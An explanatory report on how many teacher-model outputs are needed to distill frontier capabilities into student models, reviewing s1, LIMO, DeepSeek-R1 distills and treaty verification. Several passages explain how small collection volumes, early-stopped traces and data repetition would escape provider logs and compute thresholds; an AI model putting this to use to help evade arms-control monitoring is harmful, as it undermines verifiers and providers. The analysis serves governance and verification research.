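# How much teacher output it takes to distill frontier AI capabilities into a student model

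## What is being counted, and why the count matters for an arms-control agreement

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger or more capable, and the aim is to transfer some of its ability to a student that costs less to build or run. AI companies do this constantly with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic described distillation as a legitimate way for a laboratory to make smaller, cheaper versions of its own products, but accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its model Claude through about 16 million exchanges.

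A government that has agreed not to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), or lacks the chips to do so, could do the same by buying access to someone else's model, collecting its answers and training its own model on them. Anyone verifying the agreement would want to know how many answers that takes and whether the company selling access would notice.

### From probabilities to text

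Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Their models were classifiers, which take an image or a slice of speech and choose among fixed labels. A classifier computes a score $z_i$ for each label $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

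$T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose a photograph of a BMW gets a score of 10 for "BMW", 4 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, and the last two are too small to have much effect on training. At $T=5$ they become roughly 70%, 21% and 9%. The student then has to match all three numbers, so it learns that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't show.

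On a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when it trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single constant that made the student too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had never seen one in training. Full probabilities carry a lot of information per example, and Hinton and colleagues concluded that a student trained on them often needs much less data.

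A language model is also a classifier. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The 2015 method therefore works for language models too, provided the student's developer can see the teacher's probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, showed how to distill without them. They trained a machine translation teacher, had it translate the whole training set, and then trained the student on those translations as if they were ordinary data. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of the translation literature, calls matching probabilities "soft distillation" and training on finished text "hard distillation".

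Hard distillation is usually the only kind possible through a commercial service. Customers send requests through a chat window or, from their own software, through an application programming interface (API), and they receive text. The technical form from 2015 is not possible this way because APIs do not expose the information it needs, as the newsletter Interconnects points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, found no evidence that the laboratories accused of mass distillation had obtained token probabilities or complete hidden reasoning. Some services have revealed more than others, which changes the number of queries a student needs. The everyday meaning of "distillation" has shifted accordingly. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) defined it as prompting one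 model for outputs that can serve as another's training data.

### What training on text does

The usual way to use such text is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training of an existing model to predict the tokens of given example responses. In the notation of Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, lightly simplified, the student's training minimises

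$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_S\left(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t};\, \theta\right)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a prompt, $y$ the teacher's response to it, $y_t$ the response's $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ everything in the response before that token, $\theta$ the student's adjustable parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of kept examples. Given the prompt and the teacher's response up to some point, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token the teacher wrote, so it is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adds up these losses over each response, averages the totals over the collection, and adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower the average.

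Each position gives the student only one token, whereas soft distillation would give it a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This loses information, but less than the digit experiment suggests. In that experiment, a hard label was one choice among ten for a whole image, whereas a worked solution of 5,000 tokens gives the student 5,000 targets, including the intermediate steps.

The formula also gives mistakes in the teacher's text the same weight as insights. Luo and colleagues compared students trained on 10,000 responses that contained abandoned lines of reasoning with students trained on 10,000 that did not, and the second group generally performed better. This is one reason developers ask the teacher for several answers to a question and discard most of them.

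The teacher also need not be available during training, because $\mathcal{D}$ is a file. A state can collect it in one year and train on it in another, in a different building, or get it from someone else. Only variants such as on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, need the teacher during the training run.

### Queries, exchanges, examples and tokens

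Providers, the companies that run the teachers, report distillation campaigns in exchanges: one request and its response. Research papers mostly report training examples, meaning a prompt and response that stayed in the final set. A query is one request to the teacher, whether or not anyone later uses the answer. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's task, an agent being a model that acts through tools such as a code editor or a browser. The record holds its actions, the tools' results and its corrections. (Luo and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any worked solution.)

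A headline figure of "1,000 examples" can therefore correspond to very different amounts of traffic. The table gives three invented cases that each end in 1,000 training examples.

| Case | Exchanges | Tokens the teacher writes | Tokens the teacher reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 maths problems, one answer each | 1,000 | 5 million | 0.2 million |
| The same problems, three answers each, one kept | 3,000 | 15 million | 0.6 million |
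| 1,000 agent tasks of 40 exchanges each | 40,000 | 20 million | 1,180 million |

In the first case, a problem takes 200 tokens and an answer 5,000, so the total output is 5 million tokens, the length of a few dozen novels. The three-to-one ratio in the second row is realistic. Luo and colleagues collected three solutions to each of 30,000 questions, then built training sets of 30,000 examples from the 90,000 candidates. Their teacher was a model anyone can download, but a commercial provider would have logged 90,000 queries, three times the number of examples the paper reports.

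Agent work departs furthest from a simple count. Most models keep no memory between requests, so the customer's software resends the whole history each time. In the third row, a task opens with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each exchange adds 500 tokens from the teacher and 500 from a tool. By the fortieth exchange, the teacher reads 49,000 tokens to write 500. Over the whole task it reads 1.18 million tokens and writes 20,000, while the finished trajectory, without repeats, is about 50,000 tokens long. Doubling the task to 80 exchanges more than triples the number of tokens the teacher reads.

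Tokens the teacher writes are the closest measure of what the student gets, because the SFT loss is summed over them. Tokens the teacher reads add to the customer's bill and the provider's logs, but they teach the student almost nothing when the teacher reads them again. Estimates that mix the two can be badly misleading. Interconnects converted Anthropic's exchanges into tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion for the two largest campaigns. If those tokens were mostly long written answers, they would make an enormous training set. If they came from agent sessions like the invented ones above, where the teacher wrote 500 of the roughly 30,000 tokens in an exchange, only a small fraction would be usable text.

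Some queries produce no training examples. Sokhansanj's definition of distillation includes using a frontier model to judge a student's attempts during reinforcement learning (RL), training that scores a model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. The judge may read a 5,000-token attempt and return a single number. According to Interconnects, most distillation also uses many tokens to clean and refine existing data and produces only a few good training tokens.

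### Why a verifier would count text

Proposals for international limits on AI mostly count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than teacher output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban the largest training runs, subject mid-sized ones to inspection and leave small ones alone. Inspectors would enforce it by locating AI chips and monitoring their use. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, while operations can be counted. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods likewise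 calls compute a useful, though imperfect, proxy for capability. Chips are also easier to inspect because their supply chain is narrow.

Distillation makes training compute a weaker proxy for capability, because someone else has already done most of the computing. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists three uses of computing behind a distilled model: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce its outputs, and training the student. Rules typically count only the last. The paper gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the computing used to train the teacher. This ratio should not be applied to frontier models, because DistilBERT learned from its teacher's probabilities and its task was modest by present standards, but rules that count only the student's training would still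 leave out the teacher's computing.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a study of treaty verification, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty hardware-based ways to monitor and enforce limits on AI. Ansari listed distillation among the things that erode compute limits, since it can yield comparable capabilities while keeping a developer under the threshold, and concluded that mechanisms tied to training compute must eventually be supplemented by evaluating what models can do or what they output.

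The gap could be wide under the MIRI draft. Anyone planning a training run above $10^{22}$ operations would have to hand over the training data in advance, and a file of answers from another company's model might well stand out. The draft requires no report below that threshold, and fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student for one pass on 5 million tokens takes about $10^{18}$ operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The draft also deliberately leaves existing models in service, so the teacher would go on answering questions on approved chips. Inspectors could watch those chips but could not tell from them that a customer was collecting the answers as training data.

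The traffic between customer and provider remains observable. Scher and colleagues mention one way to restrict it, which is to bar countries outside the agreement from using models through APIs. Export controls on chips already face the same difficulty. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines them, but adds that harvesting outputs at scale itself requires advanced chips. Interconnects considers accessing a "banned" API far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors and setting them up.

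A check on traffic would not have to stop every query. Ansari argues that the sensible standard for chips is the one the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to nuclear material, where cheating may be possible but leaves evidence. For text, the most likely evidence is volume, so two quantities matter. The needed volume is the number of queries and tokens required for a stated gain in a stated student. The noticed volume is the traffic at which a provider has detected a campaign. Provider logs are a serious safeguard if the needed volume is far larger than the noticed volume, but close to worthless if a few thousand ordinary-looking requests are enough. Either way, logs cover only teachers accessed through a provider's service, because a model with public weights can be downloaded once and queried privately without limit.

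How much ability a student model gains from a teacher's text is in dispute. Sokhansanj argues that nobody yet knows whether distillation substantially improves models near the frontier or mainly helps smaller ones, and wants the US government's AI testing centre to find out.

### How the studies measure a gain

Most experiments report the student's score before and after on one of a handful of public tests:

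- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has fifteen problems per paper with whole-number answers. A year's two papers make thirty, so a single problem moves the score by more than three points.
- MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from a larger collection of school competition mathematics.
- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written by specialists to defeat a web search.
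- LiveCodeBench gathers programming-contest problems with their dates, so that testers can use ones published after a model's training.
- SWE-bench takes real bug reports from open-source software and requires a change to the code that passes the project's own tests.

Several of these benchmarks are now largely too easy for the strong models of 2026. Scores began climbing early. Epoch AI records a jump from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, after a small amount of extra training aimed at reasoning. A thirty-point gain on AIME shows that a student has changed, but it is weak evidence of how close the student is to the current frontier.

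There are three views on how much teacher output is needed. The first is that about a thousand well-chosen examples are enough, because a good student already has most of the ability and only has to be shown how to use it. The second is that useful transfer takes hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, and that the small-data results do not generalize beyond the narrow tests that produced them. The third is that no amount of teacher output is enough by itself, because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning from their own attempts, which a student's developer has to generate and score itself.

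## The case that about a thousand examples are enough

During pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning, a language model trains on trillions of tokens of general text, including a great deal of worked mathematics and science. A good pretrained model can therefore already do most of the individual steps in a hard problem. By default it doesn't work at length or check itself, but proponents of this view claim that a few hundred demonstrations can change that.

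The idea that about a thousand examples are enough is older than reasoning models. *LIMA* (2023) used 1,000 prompt-response pairs to tune a pretrained model into an assistant, on the hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later tuning mostly teaches it format and style. Two papers from early 2025 extended the claim from style to competition mathematics.

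### s1: a thousand answers from Gemini

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce OpenAI's result with o1, a model whose answers improve when it works on them for longer. They gathered 59,029 questions from sixteen sources. More than half were maths problems from websites. The rest included science olympiads, AIME papers from 1983 to 2021, the SAT and LSAT, the probability section of Stanford's qualifying exams for statistics PhD students, and brain-teasers from interviews for trading jobs. They sent each question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking through its API and kept the answer and the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working the model writes before answering. They removed questions that overlapped with the benchmarks they planned to use.

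They then cut the pool in three stages:

- **Quality.** They dropped questions on which the API had returned an error, which left 54,116, and then those with formatting faults such as references to missing images, which left 51,581. From sources they trusted they took 384 examples without further filtering.
- **Difficulty.** Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, attempted every question, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the attempts. Any question that either model solved was thrown out, and 24,496 remained.
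- **Diversity.** Claude sorted those questions by subject. Muennighoff and colleagues picked a subject at random, drew one question from it with a preference for long traces, and repeated this until they had 1,000 examples covering 50 subjects.

The finished set, s1K, contains about 4.7 million tokens. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The same model had been one of the two difficulty filters, so it had already failed about six in ten of the training questions. The other 384 had skipped that filter. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

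To find out whether the filtering mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same student on other selections from the pool.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student as released) | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1K, all three filters | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Random choice | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Even spread over subjects | 1,000 | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
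| Longest traces | 1,000 | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The main evidence is in the last row, where adding the other 58,000 examples increased training from 7 chip-hours to 394 but the student solved only one more AIME problem out of thirty. Selection seems to matter a good deal on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the loss from the three cruder selections as around 30% on average, though in points it is smaller, between 13 and 23. Selection hardly matters on MATH-500, where any thousand examples from the pool took the student above 90%.

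These comparisons are noisy because AIME has so few problems. The 95% interval for the whole pool's score relative to s1K's runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the experiment can't exclude a substantial benefit from the larger set. It shows fairly clearly that a thousand filtered examples beat a thousand random ones on AIME, with an interval of 3 to 27 points.

### Budget forcing

The headline score for s1 is higher than the 50.0% in the table because it uses budget forcing, a way to control how long the trained model thinks before answering. A reasoning model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking and is about to answer. To shorten the thinking, the software inserts the marker itself, and the model has to give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the software suppresses the marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model carries on. In the paper's example,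 the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question and counts three.

With budget forcing, s1's AIME 2024 score rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems, and its GPQA Diamond score rose from 56.6% to 59.6% in the same set of runs. Forcing the model to continue six times brought no further improvement, and suppressing the end-of-thinking marker too often could send it into repetitive loops. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested fourteen reasoning models, adding "Wait" up to twelve times for some of them, and concluded that extra thinking is not yet effective for tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

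Budget forcing requires no extra queries to the teacher. The student does the additional thinking on its owner's chips, where the teacher's provider can't see it. On AIME 2024, budget forcing brought s1 to within about three points of its teacher, Gemini, which scored 60.0%, and well past OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 44.6%. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge of science, o1-preview was still far ahead, at 73.3%.

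### LIMO and its hypothesis

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the same student and even fewer examples, 817 in all. They started with a far larger pool, tens of millions of maths problems, and discarded those that a small maths model could solve in a few attempts. They then tested stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, on the rest and kept only the problems that even these models often failed to solve. Finally, they sampled from the remaining problems to keep the set varied.

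The solutions came from official answers, human experts, R1 and smaller models. Ye and colleagues read through the correct ones together and concluded that the good ones were clearly organised, gave more space to difficult steps, explained things gradually, and checked intermediate results very often. They then used rules and a language model to pick solutions with those qualities. LIMO therefore mixes distillation with human editing, and its 817 examples are not a count of queries to any model.

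The student went from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500. Its average across ten benchmarks rose from 49.9% to 72.8%. Scores also rose on the Chinese exams among them, although the training set had no Chinese problems. Ye and colleagues highlight a 40.5-point lead over training on 100 times as much data, but that data was NuminaMath-100k, a set of ordinary written solutions that made the student worse than before training. A fairer comparison is with OpenThoughts-114k, which has 114,000 examples with solutions by R1. LIMO beat it by 14.5 points.

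Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Muennighoff and colleagues reported a score of 26.7% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before further training, while Ye and colleagues reported 16.5% for the same model on the same thirty problems.

Ye and colleagues call their explanation of these results the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis. They argue that the number of examples needed to bring out complex reasoning depends on how completely pretraining has covered the relevant knowledge and how well the examples show the model how to use it, given room to write long answers, rather than on how hard the task is. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that any sophisticated reasoning ability could be activated with very few examples once both conditions hold. They likewise see reinforcement learning as an expensive search for good demonstrations that someone could instead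 write or select directly. Muennighoff and colleagues conjectured a similar explanation for s1. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis that presents s1 as its own work, later restated that conjecture as a finding that 1,000 examples suffice, "revealing that reasoning capability is latent in pretrained weights."

Three further experiments in LIMO bear on the hypothesis. The most telling one replaces the student with its predecessor, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, which has the same architecture and size but was pretrained on poorer data, particularly in mathematics and code. After training on the same examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the student in the main experiment. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) also got poor results when it trained a weak student on LIMO data. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from Meta, scored under 5% on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers. These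 results fit the hypothesis, but they also imply that a state with a poor student gets very little from a thousand examples.

In the second experiment, Ye and colleagues took 500 problems and trained the student on solutions of five grades of quality. The student scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 when trained on the best solutions than when trained on the worst, which were bare lists of steps with almost no checking.

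The third experiment is the closest to plain distillation. R1 wrote solutions to 500 past AIME problems, with no human contribution, and the student scored 51.5% on AIME 2024 after training on them. That was about 16 points higher than after training on easier problems. This suggests that the minimum number of teacher queries, if there is one, is in the hundreds.

The student may have seen the 2024 problems in pretraining, but it also scored 44.6% on the AIME exams of February 2025, which are newer than the student, according to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) ran a later version, LIMO-v2, many times on the 2025 exams and found an average of 54.1%, with single runs ranging from 33% to 70%. So the gain was real on unseen problems, although Qwen3-Thinking, a model built to reason, averaged 80.4% in the same test.

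### Has the effect held on newer students?

For students that don't yet reason, about a thousand examples are mostly enough. The best evidence comes from *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026). They took three newer models straight from pretraining and fixed training at 51,200 updates, with one example per update. A run could use 51,200 different examples once each, 400 examples 128 times each, or anything between. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

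| Different examples × passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 6,400 × 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 × 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 1,600 × 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 800 × 64 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 400 × 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

The number of different examples barely mattered for Olmo3-7B between 400 and 3,200, but it did matter for the Qwen students, and the smallest one did best with 6,400. All three students did badly when they saw 51,200 examples once, partly because they hadn't learned to finish their answers. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers before running out of space after a single pass, against 89% after 32 passes. The first row therefore shows that one pass is too few, and a developer with 51,200 examples would go over them more than once.

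Kopiczko and colleagues drew their examples at random after basic filters for length and completeness, without selecting for difficulty or diversity. They also trained Olmo3-7B only on traces that ended in a wrong answer, and it did about as well as when trained on correct ones (40.0% against 37.3% on AIME 2024, 33.3% against 34.2% on AIME 2025). This is hard to reconcile with LIMO's emphasis on quality unless the form of the reasoning matters more than its correctness. A long, self-checking attempt that fails still shows the student how to reason at length, while LIMO's lowest-rated solutions do not. If that is right, a collector can skip much of the filtering that left s1 with 1,000 examples from 59,000 queries.

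More data still helped when the teacher was good. With Qwen3-8B as teacher and sixteen passes over the data, Olmo3-7B averaged 26.1% after training on 400 examples and 35.5% after 1,600. Both dataset sizes fall within the range this view covers, but the improvement is evidence against the idea that a few hundred examples are enough for a student to learn everything it can from a teacher.

Small training sets are routine in other work from 2026. Before its main experiment, *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,000 traces so that it would write out its reasoning. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) selected 1,000 examples from M23k, which has about 23,000 medical questions, and trained a student that came within 0.6% of one trained on the full set. In mathematics, it took 5,000 examples to match OpenThinker-7B, which was trained on 89,000. *Collaborative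 Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) reports that 10,000 curated examples did for a 1.5-billion-parameter student what otherwise took 600,000. The savings are large in each comparison, but the number of examples used has risen, and "about a thousand" looks like the lower end of a range that reaches ten thousand for small students.

However, fine-tuning on existing traces can harm a student that already reasons, as many good open models now do. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) briefly fine-tuned such models on existing traces. Qwen3-1.7B's average score on four sets of competition problems fell from 34.0% to 5.1% after training on OpenThoughts data, and to 28.0% after training on another dataset. Olmo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 60.1%. A larger set did not prevent the decline in *CHIMERA* (2026), where training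 on the full OpenThoughts-114k left Qwen3-4B-Thinking worse than before, while a compact set of harder synthetic problems raised its score by 5.3 points on AIME 2024 and 4.3 on GPQA Diamond.

Starting from a plain pretrained model doesn't avoid this problem. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on the same coding data from a stronger teacher. The base model improved but remained about 11% behind the original Qwen3-8B. The reasoning model moved further ahead when it was trained on data that the teacher and student wrote together.

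The original result has held up. Training on about a thousand examples is a cheap way to turn a capable model that gives short answers into one that reasons at length. That was a large jump in early 2025, but in late 2026 it takes a student roughly to the level of models that a state can download. The evidence that a thousand examples can take a student beyond that level is much weaker.

### What a provider could see if the view is right

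Distillation at these volumes gives a provider almost nothing to detect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the 1,000-example result and warns that distillation can speed the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models. At one exchange per example, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories would fill 16,000 datasets the size of s1K.

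s1K is also small compared with ordinary business use. In the previous section's hypothetical agent task, a coding agent sent 40 requests and the teacher wrote 20,000 tokens. Twenty-five such tasks produce as many requests as s1K has examples, and a small software team could run them in a day. The s1K answers are long, though, so their 4.7 million tokens equal the output of 235 tasks, a day's use for a larger company. Collected over a month, the set comes to 33 questions and about 160,000 tokens a day. That is the output of eight agent tasks, which one busy developer might run.

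The teacher's responses to discarded questions can also be shorter. According to *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026), the first 100 tokens of a trace are enough to identify difficult examples, and the first 1,000 are enough to choose a varied set. A collector could stop most traces early and request full answers only to the questions worth keeping.

Training the student on the same data many times wouldn't bring its compute near the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Kopiczko and colleagues note that s1 was trained for five passes over its data, and even 128 would use only about a hundredth of the threshold. This repetition replaces teacher output with compute used to train the student, which the provider can't observe.

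Sometimes there would be no queries to detect, because Muennighoff and colleagues and Ye and colleagues published their datasets, so anyone can download the teachers' answers. In *Import AI 399*, a newsletter issue from February 2025, Clark expected recipes this easy to lead to tens of thousands of reasoning models. The same issue covered SYNTHETIC-1, a free collection of 1.4 million reasoning examples from R1. Clark's one condition for the s1 recipe was that someone can generate traces from an existing powerful model.

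If this view is right, the student's ability comes from pretraining, so a verifier would do better to monitor the student model than to count queries to the teacher. Pretraining takes enormous amounts of computing, which chip inspectors have some chance of detecting. A state that had never trained a strong base model would need to get one elsewhere, most reliably from the open models already in circulation, which no agreement can recall.

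## The case that useful transfer takes hundreds of thousands of examples or more

People who argue for large datasets can accept the AIME scores of s1 and LIMO. They claim that a generally useful model also has to write code, follow instructions and hold a conversation, and that each of these skills requires its own examples. The main evidence is a group of small models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released in January 2025 alongside R1, its open reasoning model.

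### How DeepSeek made its 800,000 examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training in several stages. DeepSeek tuned a large pretrained model on a few thousand examples, then applied RL on problems with checkable answers. The resulting model, an unfinished version of R1, generated the reasoning examples. It answered each prompt several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers, a procedure known as rejection sampling. Simple rules checked some answers, for instance by comparing the final number with the known one. DeepSeek's older model V3 checked others against a reference solution. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that was hard to read because it mixed languages, ran on in long paragraphs or contained blocks of code.

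DeepSeek produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. About 200,000 more cover writing, factual questions, translation and some software engineering. Part of this second set came from the data DeepSeek had used to tune V3. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Total tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 6,094 | 2.41 |
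| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 1.57 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 0.05 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.03 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 0.25 |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4.31 |

The whole set has about 900 times as many tokens as s1K. It is less broad than the number of examples suggests, since maths and code make up 92% of the text. The table counts only the answers that DeepSeek kept. If DeepSeek generated three answers for each one it kept, the ratio in Luo and colleagues' work, the reasoning examples alone would have taken 1.9 million queries.

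### The students and their scores

DeepSeek trained six students with SFT alone, making two or three passes over this data. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family. Guo and colleagues expected RL to improve the students substantially, but they wanted to show what distillation could do by itself.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
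| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

All six students were trained on the same text, so the differences in their scores come from the models themselves. The smallest beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3% but scored far lower than GPT-4o on science and coding. Above 14 billion parameters, larger students improved only a little on AIME and somewhat more on GPQA Diamond.

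The 32-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher in mathematics. It scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, against 74.0% for the unfinished version of R1 that generated its reasoning examples. The student trailed by more on GPQA Diamond (62.1% against 70.7%) and LiveCodeBench (57.2% against 63.5%).

Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B without a teacher, running RL directly on it with sixteen attempts at each of 32 questions per training step. The result was worse than the distilled model. Even the distilled 14B student beat QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model with more than twice as many parameters, by 69.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024. R1's text evidently gave the student something it did not find through its own attempts. That is a good argument for a strong teacher, but it doesn't show that the student needed 800,000 examples.

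### The comparison with s1

DeepSeek's 32B student, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is the natural comparison for s1, which has the same size, comes from the same family and also used only SFT. Even against s1 with budget forcing, R1-Distill was ahead by about 16 points on AIME 2024, though by less than three on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. It would be easy to credit the difference to 800 times as much data, but the two models differ in several other ways:

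- **Starting checkpoint.** s1 began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned as an assistant. DeepSeek began with the plain pretrained model.
- **Teacher.** s1 learned from Gemini, which scored well below both R1 and its unfinished version on AIME 2024.
- **Correctness.** DeepSeek kept only correct answers, while Muennighoff and colleagues judged just 53.6% of the answers in s1K to be correct.
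- **Test settings.** DeepSeek sampled up to 64 attempts at each question, with some randomness, and averaged the scores. s1 made one attempt, always choosing the most probable next token. Guo and colleagues found that this makes models with long outputs repeat themselves more and their scores less stable.

Budget forcing is another difference in the test settings, though probably a small one. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that s1's scores rise with thinking length largely because the shorter lengths come from cutting the model off. Models trained with RL, by contrast, learn to think for longer and exceed their earlier peak scores.

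A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of the teacher from the effect of the amount of data. They had R1 answer the same 1,000 questions and trained the same student on the new answers to produce s1.1. The table shows s1 and s1.1 without budget forcing. R1-Distill's AIME 2025 score comes from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), and its other scores come from DeepSeek.

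| Student | Examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | R1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | R1 | 72.6 | 56.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Changing the teacher added seven correct answers out of thirty on AIME 2025 and removed most of the difference on GPQA Diamond. The clearest remaining gap is on AIME 2024, where R1-Distill leads by about five problems, but even that gap is uncertain. When Muennighoff and colleagues presented s1.1, they listed R1-Distill at 58.3% on AIME 2024 and 49.6% on AIME 2025, which would make the two models equal. Their AIME 2024 figure looks too low, because Ettinger and colleagues averaged 32 attempts and got 70.3%, close to DeepSeek's own result. However, s1.1's score comes from a single run, and single runs on AIME can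 differ widely, as LIMO-v2's did.

When both students learn from R1, the other 799,000 examples seem to help the student solve a few more AIME problems but barely improve its scores on MATH-500 or GPQA Diamond. Proponents of large datasets can accept this because most of DeepSeek's data would not have helped on these three tests. A quarter of the examples are code, and another fifth are general requests.

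### What it takes to be good at more than maths

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that published all the training data along with the models. Ettinger and colleagues tested the models and their competitors on a much wider range of tasks. In the table, IFEval and IFBench measure how precisely a model follows instructions, such as a required format. In AlpacaEval, another model judges the answers to ordinary chat requests.

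| Test | Qwen2.5-32B as released | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Olmo 3 32B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 13.4 | 56.3 | 66.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 49.9 | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 78.7 | 83.9 |
| IFBench | 36.7 | 23.8 | 37.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 81.9 | 26.2 | 69.1 |

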